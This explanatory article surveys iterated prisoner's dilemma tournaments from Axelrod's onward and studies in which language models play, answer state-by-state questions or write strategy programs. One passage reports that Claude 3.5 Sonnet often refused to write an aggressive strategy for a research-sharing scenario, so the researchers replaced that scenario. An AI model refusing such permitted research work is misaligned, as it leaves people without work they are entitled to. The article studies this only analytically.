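# Language models writing strategies as programs for iterated-game tournaments

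## The iterated prisoner's dilemma and its tournaments

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet two cooperators score more than two defectors. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play repeatedly and can react to earlier rounds. Biologists, economists and political scientists use it as a model of cooperation between parties when no authority can enforce a deal. Much of what they know about playing it comes from tournaments between computer programs, which play whole matches without human intervention. People wrote the programs for the first such tournaments, around 1980. Researchers have since begun to ask language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can produce both prose and working code, to write them.

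### Payoffs, and why repetition matters

Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) set out the payoffs that later tournaments have mostly kept. Each cell below lists the first player's points first.

| First player's move | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, if the second player cooperates, the first player scores 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second player defects, the first scores 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Game theorists say that defection dominates because it scores higher against either move. The second player can reason the same way, and the two then get 1 point each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other over repeated rounds would average 2.5 points each per round, which is also less than 3.

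Repetition alone does not remove the incentive to defect. If both players know that the match lasts exactly 200 rounds, a defection in round 200 cannot be punished later. Both will therefore defect in that round whatever happens in round 199, which makes defection the better choice in round 199 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, people do not play this way in practice. They treat long matches of known length much like matches of unknown length, except in the last few rounds. The argument also makes the strong assumption that each player stays certain of the other's rationality even after a long run of cooperation that the theory rules out.

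With a good enough chance of another round after every round, cooperation can pay. Let $w$ be that chance or, more generally, the weight of the next round relative to the current one. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first defection and defects forever after it. A player who always cooperates collects

$$3 + 3w + 3w^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-w},$$

and a player who defects from the start collects 5 once and 1 in every later round:

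$$5 + w + w^2 + \dots = 5 + \frac{w}{1-w}.$$

The first sum is at least as large as the second whenever $w \ge 1/2$. At $w = 0.9$, the first sum is 30 points and the second is 14.

But against an opponent who always defects, the best reply is to always defect. The best first move is therefore to cooperate with one opponent and defect against the other, and a player cannot tell them apart before the match starts. Axelrod used these two cases to prove that, when $w$ is high enough, no strategy is best against all opponents.

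### What a strategy specifies

A history is the list of both players' moves so far. A strategy is a function $\sigma$ that gives the probability $\sigma(h)$ of cooperating after each possible history $h$. If the strategy involves no randomness, $\sigma(h)$ is always 0 or 1.

That is a great deal more than any single match reveals. Each round can end in four ways, so after $t$ rounds there are $4^t$ possible histories, and a match passes through exactly one of them. After ten rounds the number is 1,048,576. To cover a match of $n$ rounds, a strategy needs an answer for

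$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + \dots + 4^{n-1} = \frac{4^n - 1}{3}$$

histories, of which the match consults $n$. For $n = 200$ the total is about $8.6 \times 10^{119}$, and the match consults 200. Since each answer can be either move, the number of strategies without any randomness is 2 raised to that total, which agrees with the order of $2^{10^{120}}$ that Knight, in *A new preprint*, gives for the whole space. Nobody writes such a table out. A program gets by with a short rule that happens to cover every case, including the cases its author never thought about.

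Very different strategies can produce identical matches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a strategy that always defects unless the opponent cooperated in one particular round, for example the fifteenth. Against an opponent who never cooperates, it is indistinguishable from constant defection. Similarly, any two strategies that never defect first will cooperate for the whole match, regardless of how many defections either would have tolerated.

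The programs in these tournaments see only the history of play. In another line of research, programs can read each other's source code before they move, which is a different game.

### Some standard strategies

A few short rules appear often, both as tournament entries and as opponents for testing new strategies. The last column gives the points each rule would earn in 200 rounds against an opponent that always defects, calculated from the payoffs.

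| Strategy | Rule | Points against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate in every round | 0 |
| Always defect | Defect in every round | 200 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the opponent's previous move | 199 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Cooperate unless the opponent defected in both of the last two rounds | 198 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Play tit-for-tat, but answer a defection with cooperation some fixed fraction of the time | about 133, if that fraction is one third |
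| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the opponent defects once, then defect forever | 199 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Cooperate first; repeat the last move if it earned 3 or 5, change it if it earned 0 or 1 | 100 |
| Forgiver | Cooperate until the opponent defects, defect once, then return to cooperation whatever the opponent did meanwhile | 100 |

Tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver all answer a first defection by defecting, but they differ in the next round. Tit-for-tat resumes cooperating only if the opponent cooperated during the punishment, while Forgiver resumes cooperating in any case. Win-stay lose-shift resumes cooperating only if the opponent defected again. If the opponent cooperated, it earned 5 points by defecting, so it keeps defecting. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, described these rules as machines with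 one or two internal states and gave Forgiver its name. They studied a version of the game in which the players take turns and sometimes make mistakes. Forgiver's rule can also be used when players move simultaneously, but it may not do as well there as it did in their simulations.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, Axelrod was dissatisfied with existing research as a guide to playing the game well. Most laboratory subjects were new to the game, and theorists tended to change the rules in ways that removed the dilemma. He invited game theorists to submit programs, and fourteen did, from psychology, economics, political science, mathematics and sociology. In a round robin, every program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program called RANDOM that chose each move by a coin flip. Each match lasted 200 rounds. Axelrod ran the whole tournament five times to get more stable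 averages and ranked the programs by points earned across all matches. A program would earn 600 points in a match if both players always cooperated and 200 if both always defected.

Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, won with an average score of 504. It was the simplest program entered. The top eight entries, with averages from 472 to 504, were all "nice", Axelrod's term for a program that is never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last couple of rounds. The best of the other entries averaged 401.

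One match shows why occasional unprovoked defections lowered a program's score so much. A program called JOSS played tit-for-tat, except that one time in ten it answered cooperation with defection. Against tit-for-tat, it first did this in round 6. Tit-for-tat retaliated in round 7, JOSS retaliated in round 8, and the two continued to take turns defecting. In round 25 JOSS made another unprovoked defection, and from then on both programs defected in every round. JOSS finished ahead, 241 points to 236, but both scores were poor.

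Axelrod credited tit-for-tat's success to four traits. It is nice because it never defects first. It is provocable because it answers a defection on the next move, so opponents do not benefit from defecting repeatedly. It is forgiving because it punishes a defection once, then cooperates again if the opponent does. It is clear because an opponent can quickly work out what it is doing and adapt. The first three are properties of the rule itself and can be checked against the scores. Clarity is harder to test because it matters only against opponents that adapt.

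Axelrod then circulated the results and invited entries for a second tournament. He received 62 programs from six countries, many of them from computer hobbyists, and RANDOM brought the total to 63. He announced that each match would have a 0.00346 chance of ending after any given move, so that programs could not plan to defect at the end. Tit-for-tat won again. Every entrant knew it had won the first tournament, and the rules allowed anyone to submit it, but only Rapoport did.

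Axelrod calculated that tit-for-two-tats would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it, and he said so in his report on that tournament. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came 24th. Others had read the same report and concluded that they could exploit a lenient field. One of their programs, TESTER, defected in the first round to see whether its opponent would retaliate. If the opponent never did, TESTER went on to defect in every other round. Because it never defected twice in a row, tit-for-two-tats never retaliated. TESTER came only 46th because less patient opponents punished it, but it still lowered tit-for-two-tats's score.

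### A ranking depends on who else enters

Axelrod tested how general tit-for-tat's victory was by constructing six hypothetical versions of the second tournament, each giving extra weight to a different type of entry. Tit-for-tat won five and came second in the other. This is decent evidence of robustness, but every version used the same submitted programs.

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, used the scores from the first tournament to test a different format. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, had the group winners meet in a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11% of the tournaments, while the original runner-up won 30%. When they matched the eight nice programs only against each other, tit-for-tat tied for last place. Nearly every match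 between nice programs gives both sides about 600 points, so their ranking depends on a few points from defections in the closing rounds.

A strategy's rank depends as much on the scoring criterion as on the tournament's format. Tit-for-tat defects only after its opponent has, so it can never finish a match ahead. It won no matches in the first tournament, and ranking by wins, as most sports do, would put it last. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) reports a tournament of 176 strategies, run 50,000 times, in which always defect beat about 162 of its 175 opponents on average but did not come near the top on points.

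They could run a field of that size because they used Axelrod-Python, an open-source library that collects strategies from the literature as tested code and runs matches between them. The library held 136 strategies when *An open reproducible framework for the study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) introduced it, and Knight later counted more than 250. Before it existed, researchers often tested a new strategy against a few opponents that they had reprogrammed from incomplete descriptions.

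The library also made it possible to rerun the second tournament. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original Fortran code for all 63 programs, changed only what modern compilers required, and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat still came first overall. It won about 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen, third in the original ranking, won about 31%. Borufsen's program is a more elaborate tit-for-tat that can break out of a cycle of retaliation and checks every 25 rounds whether the opponent looks random or hostile. With the same entrants but different random numbers, tit-for-tat therefore had roughly a one in three chance of not winning the original tournament.

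One program, known as Champion after its author, did much worse than in the original, falling from second place to twelfth. Its code counted the opponent's cooperative moves but never reset the counter for a new match, so the count could carry over from one opponent to the next. Knight and colleagues used a corrected version and could not establish whether the bug had affected the original scores.

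They then added 209 library strategies, for 272 in all, and tit-for-tat did not win the larger tournament. Borufsen's program did best among the original entries, finishing 16th. Eleven of the top fifteen were strategies that an automated search had tuned for high scores, including the winner, which looks up its move in a table indexed by the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. People had designed the other four, including a tit-for-tat variant called Omega TFT, which came third. The tuned strategies' results call for some caution because Harper and colleagues had trained them against opponents from the same library, which may have given them an advantage.

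The original field also suited tit-for-tat. The mean cooperation rate was 75% in the re-run of that field, against 63% in the enlarged one. Knight and colleagues point out that the entrants of 1980 had read about tit-for-tat's first win, and many of them built programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. Tit-for-tat usually still won when one to four library strategies were added to the original field. Across some 79 million simulated tournaments, its win rate ranged from 61% to 85%, depending on the number added. It fell well down the rankings only when the original programs were a minority of the field.

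The advice also depends on the opposing strategies. Axelrod told players not to be envious or too clever. The top strategies in the large tournament fit a different list, which Knight and colleagues take from earlier work on the library: be a little envious, feel free to be clever, and adjust to how cooperative the others are. Both lists include reciprocity and not defecting first, the latter at least in long matches without errors.

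Axelrod sent entrants the rules, a sample program and, for the second tournament, an analysis of the first. Each entrant returned a program and had no further part in the play. A language model can now enter in the same way, by reading this kind of material and writing a program. If all the entrants are language models, the field consists of whatever programs they write.

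## Asking for a move, for a reply to each situation, or for a program

Asking for a program is one way to find out how a language model would play. Most researchers have instead had the model play the game and recorded its moves. Others have described one situation at a time and asked what the model would do. All three methods are ways to learn the same function $\sigma$, but each shows a different part of it.

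### What each method shows

In turn-by-turn play, the researcher asks for one move each round and includes the history so far in the prompt. A 200-round match takes 200 queries and follows only one path through the possible histories, so the researcher doesn't learn what the model would have done on any other. The model also decides each move anew, without committing to a strategy, so it may follow one rule for 40 rounds and switch to another in round 41.

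Inferring a strategy from a model's moves takes many rounds of play and some guesswork. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They repeated each game 100 times, for a total of 10,000 moves per model against each opponent. They then scored how closely the moves matched each strategy on a list of well-known ones, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, so they could not identify a strategy that was not on the list.

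State-by-state elicitation replaces the match with a set of situations. The researcher decides how many past rounds to describe, writes out every way those rounds could have gone, and asks about each in a separate query. With one past round there are five situations: the opening round and the four possible outcomes of the previous one. With two past rounds there are 21, and with $k$ there are

$$1 + 4 + \dots + 4^k = \frac{4^{k+1}-1}{3}.$$

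If the answers vary, the researcher has to ask each question many times, but the method covers situations that a match might never reach, such as a defection by an opponent who normally cooperates. It does not show whether the model would also react to older rounds, the score or the round number, because the prompt leaves these out. The model does not commit to a strategy here either, because it answers each question without seeing its other answers, and the researcher assembles them into a strategy.

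A researcher can get a written program from a model with as little as one query. The program gives a move for every history, and the researcher can run it against thousands of opponents without querying the model again. The model cannot revise its strategy once the match begins, so a rule that works badly against some opponent will keep working badly unless the program includes a way to change it. Researchers also cannot tell from the program how the model would have played if asked for moves. A second request may produce a different program, so a single program is one sample of the strategies the model might write. Because opponents cannot read the program, committing to it does not deter them.

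### The strategy method with human subjects

Experimental economists have faced the same choice since the 1960s. Reinhard Selten introduced the strategy method in 1967. His subjects first played the game in the ordinary way to learn it. Each then wrote a complete strategy, which they could discuss with the experimenters and revise as the experiment went on. Most later experimenters have used a shorter version, asking subjects what they would do at each point where they might have to act. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) gives an example of how much more data this can produce. In one game, a first mover could either end the game or hand the decision to a second player, and only five of 66 handed it over. The strategy method produced 66 second-player responses instead of the five that ordinary play would have produced.

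Standard game theory predicts that people will make the same decisions whether they choose a move when a situation arises or state their reply to each possible situation in advance, which is called the strategy method. But people who imagine a betrayal may not react like people who have just suffered one. Brandts and Charness surveyed 29 comparisons of the two methods, of which sixteen found no difference, four found a difference and nine had mixed results. The count supports using the strategy method, but it gives every study equal weight, and a small study can easily miss a real difference.

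Punishment is the clearest exception. In all five studies that bear on it, people punished bad behaviour or rejected unfair offers less often, or less severely, when they had to decide in advance. In an earlier experiment of their own, Brandts and Charness found that subjects punished 56% of opponents who had deceived them and then acted unfavourably, but only 28% under the strategy method. In another experiment, 42% of subjects paid a small cost to punish a selfish move after it happened, but none chose to when deciding in advance. Five studies are limited evidence, but the result matters for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where retaliation is the only punishment available and cooperative strategies differ mainly in how they retaliate.

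Two of the surveyed experiments come closer to writing strategies for repeated games. Reuben and Suetens used a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first, and found almost no difference between the methods. Offerman and colleagues collected both a strategy and an actual choice from each subject in a game about cooperation between generations. Three of 31 choices contradicted the subject's own strategy. When the experimenters had recommended grim trigger, eight of 30 did, typically because a subject adopted grim trigger and then cooperated when the strategy required defection, whereas a program would have defected.

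### People who build strategies for repeated games

Axelrod's tournaments were an early use of the strategy method, with experts as subjects. *Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Romero and Rosokha, 2017) describes several later ones. In 1997, Selten and colleagues asked experienced subjects to program strategies in Pascal for a 20-period market game. Dal Bó and Fréchette asked subjects to design strategies that depended only on the previous round. These strategies then played for the subjects in matches with a 50% to 95% chance of continuing after each round. In another treatment, subjects chose from a list that included more complex strategies. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no effect of the method on cooperation, and subjects' strategies included tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always defect.

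Romero and Rosokha wanted to let people without programming experience build longer strategies from scratch. Their subjects assembled if-then rules by clicking on boxes. The "if" part was a sequence of recent outcomes, which could be any length, and the "then" part was a move. When several rules fitted the history, the longest one applied, and a default rule covered everything else. Tit-for-tat takes four rules in this system, and tit-for-two-tats takes six. Subjects began by choosing their moves directly, then built strategies they could overrule, and finally had to let the strategies play unchanged. After each round, there was a 95% chance of another.

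The ability to build strategies did not significantly change how much people cooperated. Many of the strategies behaved like tit-for-tat, grim trigger or always defect after most histories, but a significant proportion also contained a rule that defects after several consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation. Such a rule rarely applies, but it can end cooperation late in a long match, and cooperation fell between the beginning and the end of matches. In simulations, the usual statistical method for estimating strategies from moves could miss these rules, and asking the subjects only how they would respond to the previous round would have missed them too.

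People may also prefer to randomise. Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, let subjects give a probability of cooperating after each outcome instead of a single move. Most subjects used probabilities other than 0 and 1. Over time, though, their strategies became less random and moved towards tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always defect.

### Five models, five questions

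In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) carried out the most developed state-by-state study of language models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, whose makers have since released newer models. In the prompt, they listed the usual payoffs and told the model that its reward was the total points it collected over "several rounds". They never mentioned a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation or defection, and they called the cooperative move L and the other move R. They then either announced the first round or reported both players' moves in the previous round, and asked for a single letter with no explanation.

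Pal and colleagues put each of the five questions to each model 50 times. The result is a memory-one vector,

$$(p_0;\ p_{LL},\ p_{LR},\ p_{RL},\ p_{RR}),$$

where $p_0$ is the probability of cooperating in the first round and the others are the probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. The model's own last move comes first, so $p_{LR}$ applies when the model cooperated and the opponent defected. Tit-for-tat is (1; 1, 0, 1, 0).

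| Model | $p_0$ | $p_{LL}$ | $p_{LR}$ | $p_{RL}$ | $p_{RR}$ | Closest standard strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 | Win-stay lose-shift, loosely |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 1 | Between win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | Generous tit-for-tat, loosely |

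All five models always continued mutual cooperation, and only Llama ever cooperated right after the opponent alone had defected. But if an opponent defects once and then cooperates for good, Claude's vector defects once and returns to cooperation, while GPT-4o's never cooperates again.

Some of the labels in the last column fit only loosely. Gemini is labeled win-stay lose-shift, which always cooperates after mutual defection, but its value of 0.42 is slightly closer to grim trigger, which never does. In a later experiment, Pal and colleagues labeled a very similar Gemini vector as grim trigger.

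The fractions of cooperative answers may also not reflect deliberate probabilities. Four of the models ran at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model give the same answer to the same prompt. (GPT-5 instead ran with its reasoning effort set high.) Llama's 13 cooperative answers out of 50 may therefore mean that L and R were nearly tied, not that Llama had a policy of forgiving about a quarter of defections. Romero and Rosokha's subjects, by contrast, stated their probabilities, as a program must.

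A researcher who has the vectors can compute how they would score against each other without further queries. Pal and colleagues ran such tournaments for 15 experiments, leaving out those with prompts that encouraged competition or kindness. Claude's vector won 12 of them, or 11 when strategies did not play against their own copies. The field has only five entrants, and most of them never defect first, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. With the vectors in the table, both sides cooperate throughout every match that doesn't include Gemini. The ranking therefore depends on how each vector responds to Gemini's occasional defection in the first round.

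### Changing the game and the wording

Cooperation should become harder to sustain as the match becomes more likely to end. Pal and colleagues tested this by telling the models that each round had a 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% chance of being the last. By the earlier calculation, cooperating with a grim-trigger opponent at 50% earns only as much as defecting from the start.

Claude's vector was Forgiver whatever the chance of ending. Llama's was grim trigger, or very nearly, at every chance of ending, although it had been much more forgiving when the prompt mentioned only "several rounds". With that earlier prompt, Llama cooperated 49 times out of 50 after a round in which it alone had defected. It never did so once the prompt gave a chance of ending, even one of only 1%. So the sentence about ending changed Llama's strategy, but the number in it did not. GPT-5 adjusted in the expected direction.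 After a round in which it alone had defected, it cooperated 43 times out of 50 when the chance of ending was 1%, and 9 times when it was 50%.

Gemini also opened with cooperation less often as the end became more likely, but the size of the effect is unclear because Pal and colleagues' tables conflict. At a 50% chance of ending, the table of raw counts shows 10 cooperative openings out of 50 (20%), while the table of estimated strategies shows 46%. The two tables also differ on how often GPT-4o cooperated after mutual defection, but neither shows a steady rise or fall as the end became more likely.

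A second series of experiments changed the payoffs. Mutual cooperation earned 10 points, and switching from cooperation to defection gained a player $x$ points, whatever the other player did. Pal and colleagues tried every whole number from 0 to 10 for $x$. Claude's vector remained Forgiver up to $x = 9$ and became tit-for-tat at 10. Gemini's cooperative openings fell from 46 out of 50 at $x = 1$ to 5 at $x = 9$, and GPT-5 cooperated less often after any defection. Llama's answers were erratic. After a round in which only the opponent had defected, it cooperated 43, 13 and 30 times at $x = 1$, 2 and 3, and 47 times at $x = 10$. Cooperating that often at $x = 10$ is hard to defend, since two defectors then earn as much as two cooperators.

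Adding one sentence to the original prompt often had a much larger effect than either of these changes. Pal and colleagues tried nine such sentences, five of which appear below. "Near" marks an approximate match.

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Near always defect | Near always defect |
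| "Maximize your own number of points." | Always defect | Near always defect | Near always defect | Near win-stay lose-shift | Grim trigger |
| "Play like a pro." | Near win-stay lose-shift | Near grim trigger | Near grim trigger | Near win-stay lose-shift | Grim trigger |
| "Think about fair outcomes." | Forgiver | Near always cooperate | Near Forgiver | Near Forgiver | Near Forgiver |
| "Be a saint." | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Near Forgiver |

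The models mostly followed the sentences, as one would hope with an instruction like "Exploit the other agent". "Maximize your own number of points" added emphasis but no new information, since the original prompt had already said that the reward was the total number of points. Claude nevertheless went from always opening with cooperation to never doing so. Constant defection also scores poorly in a long match against a grim-trigger player such as GPT-4o's original vector.

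A model's vector is therefore specific to a prompt. It is still useful for comparing models, because all five differed in consistent ways under the same wording. But a statement such as "Claude plays Forgiver" is incomplete without the prompt.

### Ten rounds, with and without a known end

Pal and colleagues also had the models play each other turn by turn, with the full history in the prompt. Every model played every other model and itself once, for 15 games of ten rounds each. When the prompt said that the interaction would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round.

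No defection occurred in the 300 moves of those games, so they don't show how any model responds to one. Claude and GPT-4o look identical in these games, but the separate questions had already shown that one of them was Forgiver and the other grim trigger.

When the prompt said that the game would last exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected only in the last round, and did so in every game. The other four models always cooperated. None of the five followed backward induction, which extends defection from the last round to the first, but it requires each player to predict the other's reasoning. Defecting in round ten doesn't require that prediction, because defection in a final round scores higher whatever the other player does.

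When the prompt described the game as a single round, Claude and GPT-4o each defected in all 50 trials, while Llama cooperated in all 50. The last of ten rounds has the same payoffs and no rounds follow it, yet Claude and GPT-4o cooperated in it. Perhaps nine rounds of mutual cooperation in the prompt made a tenth seem natural, or perhaps the models did not connect the round number with the length of the game. The experiment ran only one game per pairing, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

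### What five numbers leave out

GPT-5's last-round defection also shows a limit of the memory-one vector. In a game against Claude, GPT-5 made nine decisions after a round of mutual cooperation, cooperating in the first eight and defecting in the ninth. A vector has only one number for that situation, $p_{LL}$, which a researcher would estimate from this game as 8/9, or about 0.89. A player using that number would have a 61% chance of defecting before the final round, which GPT-5 never did. A program can express the actual behaviour in one line by checking the round number.

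Pal and colleagues repeated the experiment with the last two rounds in the prompt, which requires 21 questions. In the one-round version, Llama had cooperated 26% of the time after the opponent alone defected. With two rounds, its response depended on the earlier one. It cooperated 38 times out of 50 if both players had cooperated in that round, but never if the opponent alone had defected in both rounds. This is close to tit-for-two-tats, which no memory-one vector can represent. GPT-5 had never cooperated after the opponent alone defected in the one-round version. In the two-round version, it cooperated 46 times out of 50 if it alone had defected in the round before, as though the two defections cancelled out.

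Even grim trigger fits into five numbers only if moves are never changed by accident. The strategy must defect forever once the opponent has defected, and five numbers are enough for this because a player who has started defecting can always see its own defection in the previous round. But if noise turns one of GPT-4o's cooperative moves into a defection, its vector keeps defecting against an opponent who has never defected. A program that checks whether the opponent has ever defected would go back to cooperating.

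Longer memory helps with some of this, but the number of questions grows fast. Remembering ten rounds would require 1,398,101 questions, even if each were asked only once. No fixed number of recent rounds is enough for a rule that depends on the whole match. For example, a strategy might defect whenever the opponent is more than 20 points ahead. Two matches can have the same last ten rounds but different scores, so the strategy may need different moves where a ten-round table has only one entry. A program can keep a running total of the score difference and compare it with 20.

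Some programs in Axelrod's second tournament already carried information from round to round. Champion kept a counter, and Borufsen's program checked on its opponent at regular intervals. These devices need only a few lines of code and a variable or two. A language model that writes a program can use them, but one that only answers questions about the previous round cannot, however well it understands the game.

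## From a prompt to a program that runs

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) developed a procedure for getting strategy programs from a language model, and several later studies have adapted it. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma in prose. GPT-4o then converted each description into Python, and the researchers checked the code and ran it in tournaments. Any of these steps can change the strategy that is finally played.

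The process starts with a prose description of a strategy because language models can do badly when choosing one move at a time. For example, they sometimes fail to detect that an opponent is copying them. In prose, a model can specify a general response to such an opponent and leave the details to the code. Many of the resulting programs included code for detecting simple patterns in the opponent's play.

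### The game and the attitude

The prompt describes the game and asks for a strategy with a particular attitude. Willis and colleagues used three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral) to compare how successful each would be.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a later version of the procedure to games with more than two players. One is a public goods game, in which each player either keeps an endowment or puts it into a pot, which grows and is split equally among all players. The prompt for this game gives the rules and payoffs with worked examples, and states that players are anonymous and cannot communicate. The model must then produce a strategy that is "adaptive and robust to a wide range of opponent behaviours", specifying exactly when to cooperate or defect and what to do in the first and last rounds.

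These questions help produce a complete strategy, but they are also hints. A model that might have overlooked the last round now has to consider it. The selfish programs in that study almost always defected in the last round, and the prompt may have contributed to this.

The word used for an attitude can also affect the program. In 2026, Willis and colleagues described one attitude as altruistic, benevolent, collective or prosocial, and the other as individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested or selfish. In a game about harvesting from a shared stock that regrows, "collective" produced programs that were on average closer to the selfish ones than to those from its three supposed synonyms, with all three models they tested. The 2025 study used only one label for each attitude, so it could not separate the effect of the attitude from that of the word.

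### Default, Refine and Prose

In 2025, Willis and colleagues also tried three prompt styles. The last column below shows how many queries it takes to produce one finished program, including the conversion to Python, if each step succeeds on its first query.

| Style | Steps before conversion | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Read the game description and write a strategy | 2 |
| Refine | Write a Default strategy, list its faults, rewrite it | 4 |
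| Prose | Write a strategy for a real-world scenario, then adapt it to the game | 3 |

Refine uses Self-Refine, in which a model criticises its own answer and then revises it. The model receives no match results, so it can correct only the faults it finds by rereading the strategy. Rewriting still raised the average score of GPT-4o's aggressive programs against its cooperative ones, from 2.09 points a round under Default to 2.57 under Refine.

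Prose is meant to get the model to reason about a situation without recognising it as a textbook game. The model receives one of four scenarios, such as a diplomatic negotiation over trade protocols. Each has the same incentives as the prisoner's dilemma but uses no game theory vocabulary. The model writes a strategy for the scenario, then receives a description of the actual game and adapts the strategy to it.

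The disguise did not work very well, since Willis and colleagues found that strategies from all three styles drew on game theory. They inferred that models will apply such ideas to real situations with a similar structure. The finished strategies are weak evidence for this, because the model has seen the game by the time it writes them. The strategies for the original scenarios would be a better test.

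Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario in which academic researchers could either share their findings with a colleague or hide them. Willis and colleagues solved the problem by replacing this scenario in the study with a version set in commercial engineering. The choices and incentives were much the same in both versions, so misconduct in science, rather than defection itself, seems to have prompted the refusals.

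Changing the scenario was reasonable because the study needed 25 aggressive strategies and a refusal doesn't produce one. But the results therefore describe Claude's behaviour only in situations where it was willing to be aggressive. Measuring how often Claude would exploit a colleague on a user's behalf would require counting the refusals.

### Checking and repairing the code

Running code from a language model can be dangerous, since nothing guarantees that the code does only what the researcher asked for. Willis and colleagues therefore checked every program by hand before running it, and used a fixed set of programs instead of generating a new one for each match. If a program had a bug, they repaired it themselves when the intended behavior was clear. When it wasn't, they deleted the strategy and generated another.

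Replacing failed strategies with new ones can change the mix of strategies in the final set. Suppose 20% of a model's strategies are elaborate and half of those fail, while simple strategies never fail. If the researcher replaces every failure with a fresh strategy until the set is full, only about 11% of the final set will be elaborate. In 2026, Willis and colleagues avoided this by discarding only the failed code and having the model convert the same description into code again. They report that nearly all programs passed on the first attempt, so there was little to correct.

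Missing programs are easier to overlook than broken ones because a tournament works with any number of entrants. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the 2025 experiments with four newer models. In the first version of the paper, two of the sets from Gemini 3.1 Pro contained 21 and 7 programs instead of 75, but the tournaments still ran normally. Completing the sets for the corrected version, which appeared in May, changed which attitude did best in one of the study's twelve main comparisons.

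### Matches by the million

For each model and prompt style, Willis and colleagues collected 25 programs per attitude, or 75 in all. Every program played every other in a match of 1,000 rounds, using the Axelrod-Python library and the standard payoffs. Some tournaments added noise, which gave each move a 10% chance of being switched to the opposite move.

One tournament of this kind has 2,775 matches and 5.55 million moves. The researchers ran each tournament 20 times, totaling 111 million moves from about 150 queries in the Default style.

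### One sentence, two programs

When a strategy's description leaves cases open, the converter has to decide how the program handles them. For example, "Punish a defection for two rounds, then cooperate" does not specify what to do if the opponent defects again during the punishment. One program might ignore such defections and return to cooperation after two rounds, while another might restart the count after every defection. The table shows both programs' moves against an opponent who always defects, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

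| Program | Moves in rounds 1 to 7 | Points in 1,000 rounds | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores defections during punishment | C D D C D D C | 666 | 0.67 |
| Restarts the count | C D D D D D D | 999 | 1.00 |

The program that ignores defections earns 0, 1 and 1 in every three rounds. With a punishment of $n$ rounds, it would average $n/(n+1)$ per round, which is one half for Forgiver's single-round punishment. It also looks much more cooperative than the other program, since it cooperates with this opponent in a third of all rounds and the other does so in only one round out of 1,000.

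Restarting the punishment count after each new defection isn't always better than ignoring defections during punishment. Suppose the program and tit-for-tat are cooperating when noise turns one of tit-for-tat's moves into a defection. The program punishes for two rounds, and tit-for-tat copies each of those defections one round later. If the program ignores defections during punishment, it earns 5, 1 and 0 in a repeating three-round cycle, an average of 2 per round. If it restarts the count, tit-for-tat's retaliation keeps triggering new punishment, and both players defect, earning 1 each per round, until noise changes another move. So a converter that always used the same reading would help the strategy against some opponents and harm it against others.

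A coder can also intend one reading of a strategy and write a program that follows the other. A natural way to write the program is to count down the remaining rounds of punishment and, when none are left, check whether the opponent's last move was a defection. Against an opponent that always defects, that move is a defection made during the final round of punishment. The coder meant the program to ignore defections made during punishment, but it immediately starts a new punishment and never cooperates again. The program runs without errors, so a check that only detects crashes will not catch the mistake.

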